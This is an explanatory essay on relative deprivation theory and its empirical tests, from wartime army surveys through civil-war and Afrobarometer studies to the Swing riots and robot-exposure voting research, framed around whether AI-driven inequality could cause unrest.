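# Relative deprivation theory and AI-driven inequality as a source of instability

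## The theory from wartime surveys to "Why Men Rebel", 1949 to 1970

Relative deprivation is the feeling of anger or resentment that comes with judging that one has less than one is entitled to, compared with some standard. The standard may be a neighbour's wage, another ethnic group's rights, or one's own income last year. Social scientists have used the idea since the 1940s to explain why discontent is only weakly related to hardship, and why some very poor people accept their circumstances while some fairly comfortable people riot.

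If anger depends on the gap between what people have and what they think they ought to have, a society can grow richer and angrier at the same time. Some people who expect AI to create great wealth also expect most of it to go to a few owners, or expect machines to take work that people had counted on, so they forecast unrest. How plausible these forecasts are depends a good deal on which comparisons make people angry and whether they act on that anger.

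The idea of relative deprivation is older than the term. Karl Marx wrote in 1847 that a small house satisfies its owner until a palace goes up next door. Alexis de Tocqueville argued in 1856 that improving conditions had helped to bring on the French Revolution. Berger and Diekmann (2015), in *The Logic of Relative Frustration*, leave open whether Tocqueville had his history right, but they treat the pattern, in which the number of frustrated people rises after reform or growth, as a real puzzle. The idea became a theory only after a very large survey of soldiers.

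### Airmen, military police and promotion

During the Second World War, the sociologist Samuel Stouffer directed the US Army's Research Branch, which surveyed about half a million soldiers on subjects ranging from drill to their officers. According to Harvard Magazine (2019), some senior officers hated the idea because they worried that asking men for their opinions would teach them to question orders. Stouffer and four colleagues published the results in 1949 as *The American Soldier*.

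Stouffer's team asked soldiers whether a soldier with ability had a good chance of promotion. Airmen were more pessimistic than military police, and well-educated men more pessimistic than men with little schooling, even though airmen and educated men rose faster. Among high school graduates who had served for one to two years, 34% of the military police held a noncommissioned rank, such as corporal or sergeant, compared with 56% in the Air Corps.

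Airmen were promoted more often than military police, yet even among promoted men, the airmen were less optimistic about promotion. *Some Notes on the Study of the Promotion Findinging* (1971), a short critique of the result, reports that among promoted men who had not finished high school, 58% of the military police thought an able soldier had a very good chance of promotion, compared with 30% of the airmen.

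Stouffer argued that each man judged the promotion system by what happened to the men around him. A military policeman hardly ever met an airman, so the airman's faster career did not bother him. If he was still a private, so were two thirds of his equals. An airman who was still a private had watched more than half of his equals move up without him. The same comparison explains why a sergeant in the Air Corps would be gloomy about promotion, which envy cannot explain. He had only joined the majority of his peers, while a sergeant in the military police had beaten most of his.

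A second version of the story is often confused with the first. Jackson Toby, who had been Stouffer's research assistant, wrote in Harvard Magazine that education and membership of the Air Corps gave men higher hopes than the army then fulfilled. In this version, the airman measures his career against his own expectations, and other men matter only because they raised those expectations. The promotion data cannot separate the two versions, because where promotions are common, a man sees more successful peers and also hopes for more himself.

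In another famous anomaly from the surveys, Black soldiers in Southern camps were more satisfied than those in Northern ones, although the South of the 1940s was rigidly segregated. Walker and Smith (2002), in *Relative Deprivation*, give the same explanation as Stouffer's team, that the soldiers compared themselves with nearby Black civilians, who were much worse off in the South than in the North.

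In *Samuel Stouffer and Relative Deprivation*, Pettigrew (2015), who admired Stouffer and had worked with him, says that Stouffer devised the concept to explain results he already had. Pettigrew now requires three things for relative deprivation: a person makes a comparison, concludes from it that they or their group are at a disadvantage, and resents the disadvantage as unfair. Stouffer's team measured none of the three. Nobody asked the airmen whom they were comparing themselves with or whether they felt cheated, and a man who says that ability goes unrewarded may be furious or may just be describing his unit. According to the 1971 critique, morale in the Air Corps was among the highest in the army, so whatever the airmen felt about promotion, it did not turn them against the service.

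The airmen's pattern can also arise without any special assumption about whom people compare themselves with. In 1977 the French sociologist Raymond Boudon proposed that better opportunities lead too many people to compete. Berger and Diekmann work through a case with six people and a few desirable posts. Staying out of the contest is worth 6.5, competing and winning is worth 9, and competing and losing is worth 5 because the effort was wasted. With one post, rational players each compete with a probability of about 43%, and on average about 26% of the group lose. With two posts, the probability rises to about 89% and the share of losers to about 56%. Nearly everyone is then competing, so further posts only reduce the number of losers.

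Frustration in this model therefore rises and then falls as opportunities improve, and with other payoffs it never rises. But when Berger and Diekmann ran the model as a laboratory game, the share of losers stayed flat or rose only slightly as posts were added. Frustration did rise on a measure that counted every comparison in the group, including those made by people who had stayed out of the competition.

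### Whom people compare themselves with

Stouffer's explanation depends entirely on whom people compare themselves with. Sociologists already called these people a reference group, a term Herbert Hyman introduced in 1942. Hyman (1960) later called relative deprivation "a close cousin" of the concept. He credited the concept's popularity to Robert Merton and Alice Kitt, who in 1950 rebuilt Stouffer's scattered explanations into a general account of reference groups.

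A reference group picked afterwards can explain almost anything. If the Black soldiers in the South had been the less satisfied ones, a sociologist could have explained it just as convincingly by saying that they were comparing themselves with white soldiers. Walker and Smith call the inability to specify in advance who compares with whom a perennial problem of the theory. As a remedy, the sociologist David Gartrell proposes studying people's social networks, which largely determine whom they see, instead of treating comparison as a free choice.

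In *Relative Deprivation and Social Justice* (1966), the British sociologist W. G. Runciman defined a person as relatively deprived of something if they do not have it, see that someone else has it (or remember having had it, or expected to have it by now), want it, and think it feasible to have it. A clerk without a pension meets these conditions if they see that the clerks across the street have pensions, want one, and think they could get one. A clerk without a yacht probably does not meet them, because a clerk is unlikely to think owning a yacht is feasible.

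Scholars have argued about the feasibility condition ever since. It seems right for the yacht, but it also implies that people who lose all hope of getting something stop being deprived of it, when hopelessness may be what enrages them. Walker and Smith recount that the psychologist Faye Crosby later cut the preconditions to two: wanting something one lacks, and feeling that one deserves it. Crosby's version centres on entitlement and does not require feasibility.

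In his 1962 survey of England and Wales, Runciman also asked people which other sorts of people were doing noticeably better than their own families. Manual workers tended to name other manual workers or people whose circumstances differed a little from their own, and some could think of nobody. They seldom named managers or professionals. Britain's class inequality was large, but it caused much less resentment than its size would suggest because most workers did not compare themselves with people so far above them.

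If that is right, an observer can infer little from the size of a gap without knowing who is comparing themselves with whom. A fortune made by strangers in another city may annoy people less than a colleague's raise. It might also annoy them more now than in 1962, because strangers' lives are much easier to see, but Runciman's survey cannot show whether it does.

Runciman's most durable contribution was to distinguish egoistic from fraternal deprivation. Egoistic deprivation, which most researchers now call individual deprivation, is the feeling of being personally worse off than comparable others. Fraternal deprivation, now usually called group deprivation, is the feeling that one's group is worse off than other groups. A person can feel one without the other. For example, a prosperous Black lawyer in the United States in 1966 could be content with their own career but bitter about the treatment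 of Black Americans.

Pettigrew predicts from this that individual deprivation should go with things people do for themselves, such as studying harder or stealing. Group deprivation should go with prejudice against outsiders and with acting on a group's behalf, such as by joining a protest. The passed-over airman's grievance was individual, so on this reasoning he would have been more likely to apply for a transfer than to mutiny.

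### Growth, then a sudden reversal

The American political scientist James Davies wanted to explain revolutions rather than the attitudes Stouffer and Runciman had studied, and he focused on how people compare their situation with the past instead of with other people. "Toward a Theory of Revolution" (1962) argued that revolutions are most likely when a long period of economic and social improvement is followed by a short, sharp reversal. During the good years, people come to expect further improvement. When conditions worsen, their expectations keep rising for a while, and the gap between what they expect and what they have becomes intolerable. They fear losing everything they have gained. The theory became known as the J-curve because, on a graph, actual conditions rise for a long time and then turn down, like a letter J tipped on its side.

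Davies's main cases were Dorr's Rebellion of 1842 (an armed attempt in Rhode Island to extend the vote to men without property), the Russian Revolution of 1917 and the Egyptian Revolution of 1952. He thought these cases supported his theory, and that data on other civil disturbances did so "tentatively". He could not observe the public mood in any of them, so he relied on signs he admitted were crude, such as strikes, rural uprisings, unemployment and the cost of living. He said interviews would have been better but were harder to get.

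A bigger weakness is that Davies chose three cases that all ended in revolt. Many countries have had a long boom followed by a slump, and three revolutions cannot show how many of those slumps passed peacefully. Later researchers looked for the peaceful cases, and their results did not help the case for the J-curve. Still, Davies drew attention to whether people's circumstances are improving or worsening, which a snapshot of rich and poor leaves out.

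### Gurr's model of rebellion

Ted Robert Gurr began *Why Men Rebel* as a dissertation in his late twenties, during riots in American cities and civil wars in former colonies, and published it in 1970. It became the standard statement of the theory in political science. Gurr's model has several steps between deprivation and rebellion, and anger can fail to lead to rebellion at any of them, but many later writers took from the book only the claim that deprivation causes rebellion.

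"Why Men Rebel" defines relative deprivation as the gap people perceive between their value expectations and their value capabilities. Value expectations are the goods and living conditions people believe they have a right to. Value capabilities are those they think they can actually get and keep. "Value" here covers anything people want: material welfare, power (a vote, or safety from the police), and what Gurr called interpersonal values, such as status and belonging. Because both expectations and capabilities are beliefs, a government may know from its own statistics that living standards are rising and still face a furious public.

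Gurr argued that the gap produces anger, borrowing from the frustration-aggression theory of the psychologist John Dollard and his colleagues. They had argued in the 1930s that people whose goals are blocked tend to lash out at whatever they hold responsible. The amount of anger depends on how intensely people feel the gap and how many of them feel it. Missed promotions and broken marriages anger people one at a time, while a government that bans a political party takes the same thing from all its supporters at once.

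Angry people then need reasons to act, which Gurr (2011), in *Why Men Rebel Redux*, describes as beliefs about whether political action is justifiable and whether it is useful. An enraged person may think violence is wrong, or that it is justified but would achieve nothing.

The last step is a contest between the capacity of the discontented to act, which depends mostly on how well they are organized, and the government's capacity to repress their anger or channel it into something else, including reform. Gurr used the social position of the discontented to predict the form of the violence. If ordinary people are deprived and the elite is content, the likely result is turmoil, meaning riots and strikes with little organization. A deprived elite without a mass following produces conspiracies and coups. A country risks what he called internal war only when both groups are deprived.

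Gurr claimed that more intense and more widespread anger makes political violence more likely and larger, other things being equal. He never held that deprivation alone was enough to cause it. Forty years later he still stood by the core of this argument, but he took back the suggestion that people who turn to violence are acting irrationally and conceded that his critics had better understood how groups organize.

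Gurr also thought that lasting deprivation tends to fade, a claim that readers often miss but that matters a great deal for any forecast. Feeling deprived is unpleasant, and over the long run people lower their expectations to what they can get. Bartusevičius and van Leeuwen (2022) stress the implications of this in *Poor Prospects—Not Inequality—Motivate Political Violence*. A country that has been poor and unequal for generations may be fairly calm, and the danger comes when expectations or capabilities change. Gurr described three ways this can happen. The numbers below are invented, in arbitrary units, for a person whose expectations and capabilities both start at 100.

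| Pattern | Expectations | Capabilities | Gap at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decremental deprivation | stay at 100 | fall to 70 | 30 |
| Aspirational deprivation | rise to 130 | stay at 100 | 30 |
| Progressive deprivation | rise to 160 | rise to 140, then fall to 110 | 50 |

Decremental deprivation comes from loss, as after a war or a crop failure. If the loss lasts and Gurr is right about adjustment, expectations will gradually fall towards 70 and the gap will close, though the person will still be as poor as before. In aspirational deprivation, people lose nothing but come to believe they are owed more, often because others already have it. Progressive deprivation is another name for Davies's J-curve. The person in the bottom row has the widest gap, despite ending with 110, which is more than either of the others has and more than this person had at the start.

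Walker and Smith describe the American urban riots of the 1960s in similar terms. Black Americans had made economic and political gains that raised their expectations, and later improvement was too slow to meet them.

The arithmetic doesn't show whether a gap of 30 hurts as much when it comes from hoping for more as when it comes from a loss, and that is close to the main question about AI. A translator whose fees drop by a third because clients now use software belongs in the top row. A translator whose fees hold steady while the owners of AI companies grow enormously rich belongs in the middle row only if those fortunes change what the translator feels entitled to, and Runciman's survey gives reason not to assume that they will.

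### Putting a number on it

Gurr's quantities are in people's heads, and most countries had no surveys that could get at them. Income data were much easier to find. In 1979 the economist Shlomo Yitzhaki proposed a way to calculate relative deprivation from incomes alone. Take one person, list everyone who is richer, add up the gaps between their incomes and that person's income, and divide by the size of the whole population. In symbols, for person *i* in a population of *n*:

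D(i) = (1/n) × the sum of (y(j) − y(i)) over every person *j* whose income y(j) is higher than y(i)

The average of D over the population equals mean income multiplied by the Gini coefficient. The Gini coefficient is the usual measure of inequality and runs from 0, when all incomes are equal, to 1, when one person receives all the income.

Suppose three people earn 10, 20 and 60. The poorest earns 10 less than one person and 50 less than the other. These gaps total 60, and dividing by the three people gives a relative deprivation score of 20. The middle earner is 40 behind the richest and scores 13.3. The richest is behind nobody and scores 0. The average score is 11.1, which equals the mean income of 30 multiplied by the Gini coefficient of 0.37.

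If the incomes become 12, 22 and 200, everyone is richer, the poorest by a fifth. But the individual deprivation figures are now 66, 59.3 and 0, and the average has risen from 11.1 to 41.8. Part of the increase comes from greater inequality, with the Gini coefficient now at 0.54, and the rest comes from income growth. If all three original incomes had doubled, the Gini coefficient would not have changed, but average deprivation would still have doubled because every income gap would have doubled.

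This is the clearest way to show how a society could become richer and more deprived at the same time, and it resembles what people fear from an AI boom. But Yitzhaki's formula assumes that people compare themselves with everyone richer than they are, which Stouffer and Runciman had given good reasons to doubt. Suppose instead that the two poorer people compare themselves only with each other, as Runciman's manual workers mostly did. The gap between them is 10 both before and after the boom, so the third person's fortune adds nothing to their deprivation.

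The formula also leaves out past incomes. If the three incomes fall from 10, 20 and 60 to 8, 15 and 40, each person loses at least a fifth. This is a pure case of Gurr's decremental deprivation, and Davies would have expected it to cause unrest, but the index drops from 11.1 to 7.1 because the richest person loses the most money.

The index measures only incomes, so a high value shows that there are many better-off people with whom someone might compare themselves. It does not show that anyone makes the comparison, thinks the difference unfair or is angry about it.

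## What tests of the theory found, 1968 to 2025

### Gurr's 114 countries

Gurr tested the theory statistically in *A Causal Model of Civil Strife* (1968), two years before he published *Why Men Rebel*. He compared the extent of riots, plots and rebellions in 114 countries and colonies between 1961 and 1965. He had no surveys to draw on, so he inferred deprivation from conditions that he expected to cause it. Some were lasting, such as discrimination, religious divisions, dependence on foreign capital and a lack of schooling. Others were recent, such as inflation, slowing growth and new restrictions on political activity. He also scored each country on factors that might restrain or encourage strife, including the government's legitimacy, the size and loyalty of its forces, and terrain where rebels could hide.

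Gurr's deprivation measures alone had a multiple correlation of .60 with strife, accounting for 36% of the variation between countries. In the master's thesis *Relative Deprivation and Ghetto Riots*, Sekul (1976) accepted this figure but disputed Gurr's interpretation of it. Crop failures and inflation disappoint people, but they also make people poorer. Gurr's figures would look much the same if people simply revolted when life became bad enough, regardless of what they had expected.

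Sekul tried to separate misery from the J-curve as explanations by studying the riots in American cities from 1964 to 1968. Black Americans' incomes had risen for years before the riots, which made misery an unlikely explanation but a J-curve a possible one. But in about seventy large cities, his measure of deprivation had no relation to the size of the riots. The result isn't decisive, because he started with 169 cities and lacked data for more than half of them.

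### Organization against grievance

Better-known critics were reaching similar conclusions, and Pettigrew recounts their main attacks. In 1971 Clark McPhail pooled ten studies of five American riots and found scant support for the idea that deprivation explained who took part. In 1972 David Snyder and Charles Tilly examined collective violence in France from 1830 to 1960 and found that it did not follow the J-curve. A later study of Northern Ireland from 1922 to 1985 found no relationship between unemployment and political killings.

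Tilly and the sociologists John McCarthy and Mayer Zald offered a rival explanation, resource mobilization, which holds that protest depends mainly on organization, money and opportunity. These scholars argued that plenty of people have grievances at any given time, so grievances cannot explain why a revolt breaks out in one year and not another. They looked instead at things that change, such as whether the discontented have leaders and funds, and whether the government is strong enough to stop most of them from acting.

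The logic is sound if grievances are constant, but that assumption is often doubtful. A ban on a political party or the closure of a town's only factory can suddenly create a grievance. People also organize for a purpose, and their grievances help determine it.

In his 2011 retrospective, Gurr accepted much of the criticism. He agreed that research had mostly confirmed Tilly's claim that organization is the immediate source of political action, and he thought his own book had paid too little attention to group identity. He also regretted writing as though governments only respond to rebellion, when they often create the grievances behind it through discrimination and repression. But he complained that Tilly had made a "glaring omission" by never working out how grievances affect whom a movement can recruit.

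Pettigrew instead argued that most of these studies had not tested relative deprivation, because national statistics cannot show what individuals feel. Drawing conclusions about individuals from data on whole populations is called the ecological fallacy. Suppose a country's economy shrinks and riots follow. The rioters may be the people who lost their jobs, or students whose families are doing well. The second is plausible because the better-off members of disadvantaged groups often protest more than the poorest, perhaps because they have more contact with people who are better off still.

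This objection applies to the theory's supporters as well as its critics. If unemployment figures can't refute the theory, Gurr's inflation figures can't confirm it either, and Pettigrew says bluntly that "Why Men Rebel" is not a study of relative deprivation. But the ecological fallacy only rules out conclusions about individuals. Researchers can still use national statistics to study which countries are likely to have riots, as long as they don't claim to know what the rioters were thinking or feeling.

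### Asking people how they feel

Smith, Pettigrew and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analytic Critique of Relative Deprivation* (2012), found more than 860 studies that claimed to deal with relative deprivation and kept 210 that had asked people about it directly, with 186,073 respondents in 30 countries. They excluded 99 studies for inferring deprivation from statistics such as income inequality, and another 202 for inferring it from people's income, education or similar characteristics.

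On average, relative deprivation correlated weakly with collective behavior. Smith and colleagues reported an average correlation of .148, and Pettigrew reported .153 in his 2015 summary of the project. Both figures mean that relative deprivation accounted for about 2% of the variation in what people did or said they would do. In the 18 tests with the best measures, the correlation was .234, or a little over 5% of the variation.

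In a hypothetical town where half the people feel deprived and half protest, a correlation of .153 would mean that about 58% of the deprived protest, compared with 42% of everyone else. A correlation of .234 would mean about 62% and 38%. Deprived people would be more likely to protest in both cases, but many of them would still stay home, and many of the protesters would not feel deprived.

The best tests asked about feelings such as resentment or unfairness, used reliable sets of questions, and matched the kind of deprivation to the kind of behavior, as Runciman's distinction suggests they should. The match mattered in one survey of university teachers, where anger that the faculty as a whole earned less than faculties elsewhere correlated with willingness to protest (.33), while anger about one's own pay correlated with reported stress (.38).

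Asking about feelings did not by itself improve predictions of collective behavior, although theorists had long argued that anger was crucial. The average correlation was .14 for measures that included feelings and .15 for measures that only asked people whether they were worse off. The best tests probably did better because of the matching and the better questionnaires, although 18 tests are too few to be sure.

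The .234 also calls for caution because "collective behavior" here ranges from signing a petition or joining a strike to approving of political violence or taking part in a riot. A grievance that leads someone to sign a petition may be far too weak to make them riot. Nearly all the data come from surveys that questioned people once, which makes it hard to tell whether people protested because they felt cheated or came to feel cheated because they joined a protest and listened to the speeches.

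Smith and colleagues also cite an earlier review of 65 studies in which a sense of injustice, measured without any comparison, had an average correlation of .34 with collective action, higher than any they found between relative deprivation and collective behavior. They still defend asking about comparisons, because comparisons help explain why people in the same circumstances disagree about whether they are victims of injustice. That seems right about where grievances come from, but people's sense of injustice may predict who will act better than the comparison that led to it.

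The national statistics that Pettigrew objected to predicted better than individual surveys did. Smith and colleagues excluded 23 tests that used data on whole societies, and the average correlation in those tests was .51. Averaging over millions of people removes a lot of noise, so a correlation can be high between countries even when it is low between individuals. The weak results from individual surveys therefore don't show that inequality is harmless to a country.

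### Civil wars and two kinds of inequality

Economists and political scientists who study civil war mostly compare countries, and for a while their results seemed to count against any theory based on grievances. In two very influential studies, James Fearon and David Laitin (2003) and Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler (2004) found no link between a country's Gini coefficient and the outbreak of civil war. Both pairs concluded that grievances were largely irrelevant.

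Buhaug, Cederman and Gleditsch, in *Square Pegs in Round Holes* (2014), replied that the Gini coefficient measures the wrong inequality. It measures vertical inequality, the differences between individuals or households. Rebel armies usually recruit from groups, so the relevant measure should be horizontal inequality, the differences between ethnic, religious or other groups. A country with a modest Gini coefficient can still contain a minority much poorer than everyone else, and Russia is one of their examples.

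They tested this on countries around the world from 1960 to 2005, a period with 183 outbreaks of conflict that killed at least 25 people in battle in a year. To estimate each ethnic group's income, they laid a map of economic activity over a map of where the groups live. They then divided each country's average income by the income of its poorest group, so a country whose poorest group earns half the national average scores 2.

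Each additional point on this scale multiplied the odds of a civil war breaking out by about 1.4 (a logit coefficient of 0.32, with a standard error of 0.12). The Gini coefficient had no detectable effect (−0.004, with a standard error of 0.010). Political exclusion also raised the risk. The estimated yearly risk of an ethnic war for control of the government was under 0.3% in a country with almost no ethnic discrimination and 1.3% in one that discriminated against a very large group. Economic gaps between groups, by contrast, were mainly associated with wars of secession, such as those in Chechnya.

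An unusually rich group did not raise a country's risk of war. Buhaug and colleagues also tried an index that counted all income gaps between groups, and it did not predict war either. They concluded that a country with one very poor group is at greater risk of war than a country where a small elite is rich and the other groups are about equally poor.

Their model also forecast civil wars somewhat better when it used horizontal inequality instead of the Gini coefficient. Using data up to 1999, they predicted which of 130 countries would see a new civil war from 2000 to 2009. The version with horizontal inequality correctly predicted 8 of the 26 that did and missed the other 18, with 9 false alarms. The version with the Gini coefficient correctly predicted 4, with 10 false alarms.

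The income data cover only 1990, so the researchers had to assume that the ranking of rich and poor groups hardly changed in 45 years. The overall effect of group poverty shrinks considerably without a few very unequal cases (Argentina, Russia, and Thailand in some years), although its link to wars of secession gets stronger.

The Gini coefficient also helps predict some civil wars. When Buhaug and colleagues looked only at wars that were not fought along ethnic lines, a ten-point rise in the Gini coefficient, on a scale from 0 to 100, multiplied the odds of war by about 1.3. The estimate was similar when they counted only larger wars, but too uncertain to mean much. Bartusevičius (2014), in *The inequality–conflict nexus re-examined*, found a clearer effect in 77 popular rebellions that crossed ethnic lines. Income and education inequality made these rebellions more likely and predicted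 them better than average income did. So vertical inequality may well contribute to revolutions, even though it has little to do with the ethnic conflicts that make up more than half of modern civil wars.

Justino (2022), in *Revisiting the links between economic inequality and political violence*, argues that inequality leads to organized violence when rich and poor have stopped cooperating with each other and each side is well coordinated internally. Her argument is theoretical, but it includes a role for both grievance and organization, which is roughly the position Gurr had reached by 2011.

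### Who would use violence in Africa

Even a reliable link between inequality and civil war would not show that angry poor people start the wars. Inequality can also mean that whoever holds power controls most of the country's wealth, which gives rival elites a reason to fight for control. To find out whether deprivation motivates the fighters, researchers have to ask people about violence, but few people have used it or will admit that they would.

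Bartusevičius and van Leeuwen avoided the problem of small numbers by using a large survey. Between 2011 and 2013, the polling project Afrobarometer interviewed 51,587 people in 34 African countries and asked whether they had used force or violence for a political cause in the past year and, if not, whether they would if they had the chance. About 3% said they had, and just under 7% said they hadn't but would.

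The survey also asked people how their living conditions compared with their compatriots' and with a year earlier, and how they expected them to change over the next year. The table gives coefficients from logit models that include all three ratings, age and gender. Each rating runs from 0 ("much better") to 1 ("much worse"), and 95% confidence intervals are in parentheses.

| Living conditions | Had used violence | Would use violence |
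|---|---|---|
| Worse than other people's | −0.14 (−0.49 to 0.22) | 0.11 (−0.06 to 0.27) |
| Worse than a year ago | −0.34 (−0.70 to 0.01) | 0.03 (−0.20 to 0.25) |
| Expected to be worse in a year | 0.73 (0.37 to 1.10) | 0.47 (0.20 to 0.74) |

Only the expectation of decline predicted violence. An estimated 6.0% of people who expected their lives to get much better would be willing to use violence, compared with 10.3% of those who expected their lives to get much worse. For self-reported past violence, the estimates are 2.4% and 5.7%. Feeling poorer than others did predict willingness when it was the only rating in the model, but not once the expectation of decline was included.

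Bartusevičius and van Leeuwen draw their explanation from prospect theory, an account of how people choose under risk. People tend to avoid risks when they stand to gain something and take them when they stand to lose something. Someone who has always been poor would be risking their life for a possible gain, while someone who expects to lose what they have may take the same risk to prevent the loss. Once that person has suffered the loss and got used to it, they would again be taking the risk for a gain, which would explain why a past bad year made no difference.

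This is a version of Gurr's decremental deprivation in which the loss has not happened yet. The study is also one of the few serious tests of his claim that changes matter more than a steady gap. Smith and colleagues complained in 2012 that nobody had properly tested Gurr's three patterns of deprivation against each other.

However, the survey asked about living conditions, not about fairness or anger, so none of the ratings fully measures relative deprivation. People may also have hidden their involvement in violence. Causation could also run the other way, because people who already want to fight the government may have a gloomy view of the economy under it. Asking about willingness to use violence among people who had not done so in the past year reduces this last problem but does not remove it.

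The same data strongly support Pettigrew's warning about national statistics. There was almost no correlation (.04) between whether a country's economy had shrunk and whether its people expected their own lives to get worse. Bartusevičius and van Leeuwen also cite earlier work with Afrobarometer data in which measured and perceived inequality between ethnic groups were negatively correlated. If people's beliefs differ this much from the official figures, a forecaster who has only the figures is missing most of what the theory is about.

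According to the theory, group deprivation is the kind that should lead to collective violence. Sakstrup and Bartusevičius (2024), in *Group-Based Injustice, but Not Group-Based Economic Inequality, Predicts Political Violence*, used surveys of more than 37,000 people in 18 African countries to separate two beliefs that researchers often lump together: that one's group is economically worse off than others, and that it has been treated unfairly. People who thought their group had been treated unfairly were more likely to approve of violence, to say they would use it, and to say they had used it, whether or not the analysis controlled for the group's perceived economic position.

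Perceived group poverty did not predict approval of violence or willingness to use it, and people who saw their group as poorer were less likely to report having used violence. Sakstrup and Bartusevičius suggest that economic disadvantage makes people feel they have no influence over politics, and that people who feel powerless tend not to act. This would not have surprised Gurr much, since his theory was about entitlement from the start. It is a bigger problem for researchers who treat any income gap between groups as a measure of grievance.

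It is also hard to reconcile with the finding that countries with very poor ethnic groups have more civil wars. Perhaps poor groups are often mistreated as well, and the mistreatment causes the wars. Or a small number of organizers may start the fighting, in which case the attitudes of the average member matter less. Surveys in the Niger Delta make the evidence harder to interpret, since people there who thought that they or their group were worse off did show more support for violence. In one of these surveys, though, the question was whether the group got an unfair share of oil revenue, which is closer to injustice than to poverty.

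### Inequality and the internet

Runciman's 1962 survey did not settle whether people resent the rich more once they can easily see how the rich live. Gholipour and Farzanegan describe a relevant study of more than 120 countries from 1996 to 2020 in *Inequality alone doesn’t cause civil Unrest* (2025). They compared Gini coefficients with the World Bank's political stability scores and checked whether the relationship changed with the share of the population using the internet.

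Gholipour and Farzanegan found that inequality went with instability only where more than roughly half of the population used the internet. Where few people were online, more unequal countries were no less stable, and sometimes more stable. The pattern held when they allowed for youth unemployment, corruption and oil income, and when they replaced the stability scores, which rest on perceptions, with deaths in conflict. By 2024 about 71% of the world's population was online. Most Africans were still offline in 2011 to 2013, which may be one reason feeling poorer than others mattered so little in the Afrobarometer survey.

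But the study is correlational, and the effect of internet use is hard to isolate. Countries where most people are online also tend to be richer, more urban and better educated, and they mostly crossed the 50% threshold in the later years of the study, when much else was changing too. Any of these differences could make inequality more destabilizing. The threshold is also an estimate from past data and may not apply to any particular country.

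Gholipour and Farzanegan suggest two ways the internet might contribute to instability. It shows people how the rich live, which is a relative deprivation explanation, and it makes protests easier to organize, which is a resource mobilization explanation. Researchers cannot separate the two effects using country-level data.

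## Machines, lost work and unrest, from 1811 to 2026

Machines have been taking over people's work for more than two centuries, so AI forecasters can draw on a long record of displacement, the loss of jobs or tasks to machines or software. Displacement is close to a pure case of decremental deprivation, because a weaver or clerk may still expect the old wage after losing the means to earn it. The record includes serious riots, but in recent decades the main political effect researchers have found is a change in how people vote.

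### Luddites and threshing machines

In 1811, textile workers in Nottinghamshire began breaking knitting frames, and the attacks soon spread to weavers and cloth finishers further north. They called themselves Luddites, after a mythical leader named Ned Ludd. Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime in 1812, and the government sent in troops. The Nottinghamshire knitters had worked at frames for generations. They mainly objected to employers who used the frames to cut pay and turn out shoddy goods, although "Luddite" now means someone who dislikes technology.

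The Swing riots of the 1830s were larger, and historians have much better data on them. English farm laborers earned up to half of their winter income by threshing, which meant beating grain out of its husks with a flail. A horse-driven threshing machine let one worker do the work of five, and a water-driven one the work of ten. Riots broke out in Kent in August 1830, and more than 3,000 incidents of arson, looting, machine-breaking and attacks on the authorities followed across 45 counties. The army put the riots down, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences.

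In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) tested whether threshing machines had caused the riots. They searched 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to July 1830 for advertisements mentioning the machines. These advertisements usually offered a farm for sale or listed a manufacturer's customers. They added machines recorded in farm surveys and compared the locations with riots in 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 26.1% of the parishes with a recorded machine and in 13.6% of the others.

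This gap could understate or overstate the machines' effect. Farmers who feared trouble may have avoided buying machines, which would hide part of the effect. Something else about grain-growing parishes might have led to both machines and riots, which would exaggerate it. Caprettini and Voth addressed this by comparing soils. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, and wheat was hard to grow on Britain's heavy clay. Parishes entirely on heavy soil had about half as many machines, and about half as many riots, as parishes with no heavy soil. Before 1830, soil had made no difference to unrest. The method would fail if wheat districts had another new reason to riot in 1830, for example if that year's poor harvest hit wheat harder than other crops.

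By this method, each extra machine on record led to about 6.5 more riots in its parish. That is hard to believe of a single machine, and the estimate is inflated because the records miss most machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, and advertisements mentioned one in only 36 of those. If each recorded machine represents about nine real ones, the effect is closer to 0.7 riots per machine. This correction is rough, but the effect is still large compared with the average of 0.3 riots per parish.

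The effect also depended on what other work laborers could find. Caprettini and Voth split the parishes by their distance from 15 manufacturing centers, and in the nearer half the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong. Laborers there could more easily leave for a factory town. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land that laborers used to graze a cow or some sheep. Caprettini and Voth call both results suggestive, because the soil method doesn't work well in the smaller samples and they had to use simple correlations instead.

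The study measures exposure to machines rather than deprivation, because no one surveyed the laborers about how they felt. Sekul's objection to Gurr applies here too, since people who lose half their winter income are poorer as well as disappointed. Still, the weaker effect near factory towns fits the African surveys, which suggest that people turn to violence when they expect decline. The study also gives some support to resource mobilization theory. Riots were more common in densely populated parishes and in those near Elham, the Kent village where the first one took place, so the number of people who could gather and whether their neighbors had already rioted both seem to have mattered.

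Voth told the American Economic Association that the riots were like a wildfire, which needs a dry forest as well as a match. In 1830 there had been a bad harvest, news of revolutions in France and Belgium had arrived, and enclosure had made many laborers wholly dependent on wages.

Threshing machines were an extreme case. Within a few decades, they largely wiped out the winter earnings of farm laborers, the largest group of workers in most English counties. The machines created no skilled jobs, because women and boys could run them with horses. Caprettini and Voth point out that later automation has usually been more gradual, affected fewer workers at a time and often created skilled work. They describe unrest over technological unemployment as rare so far, but don't think it has to stay rare.

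### Robots, status and the radical right

Research on more recent automation looks mostly at elections. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, studied voters in 13 Western European countries between 1999 and 2015. They gave each person an exposure score based on the jobs that similar people in the region had held before robots became common, how easily machines could do those jobs, and how fast the country was adopting robots. An advantage of this method is that it still counts people as exposed after robots have pushed them out of factory work.

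More exposed people were more likely to vote for the radical right. Bocconi University, where all three researchers worked, puts the difference between people at the 75th and 25th percentiles of exposure at 3.5 percentage points, which is large given that average support for these parties was about 5%.

A calculated score can't show that anyone felt cheated, but an earlier working paper offers some clues about how exposed people felt. *We Were The Robots* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2019) found that people more exposed to automation were gloomier about their economic situation, less satisfied with democracy and felt less able to influence politics. If Sakstrup and Bartusevičius are right that people who feel powerless tend not to act, that feeling may be one reason why robots have changed how people vote but haven't caused riots.

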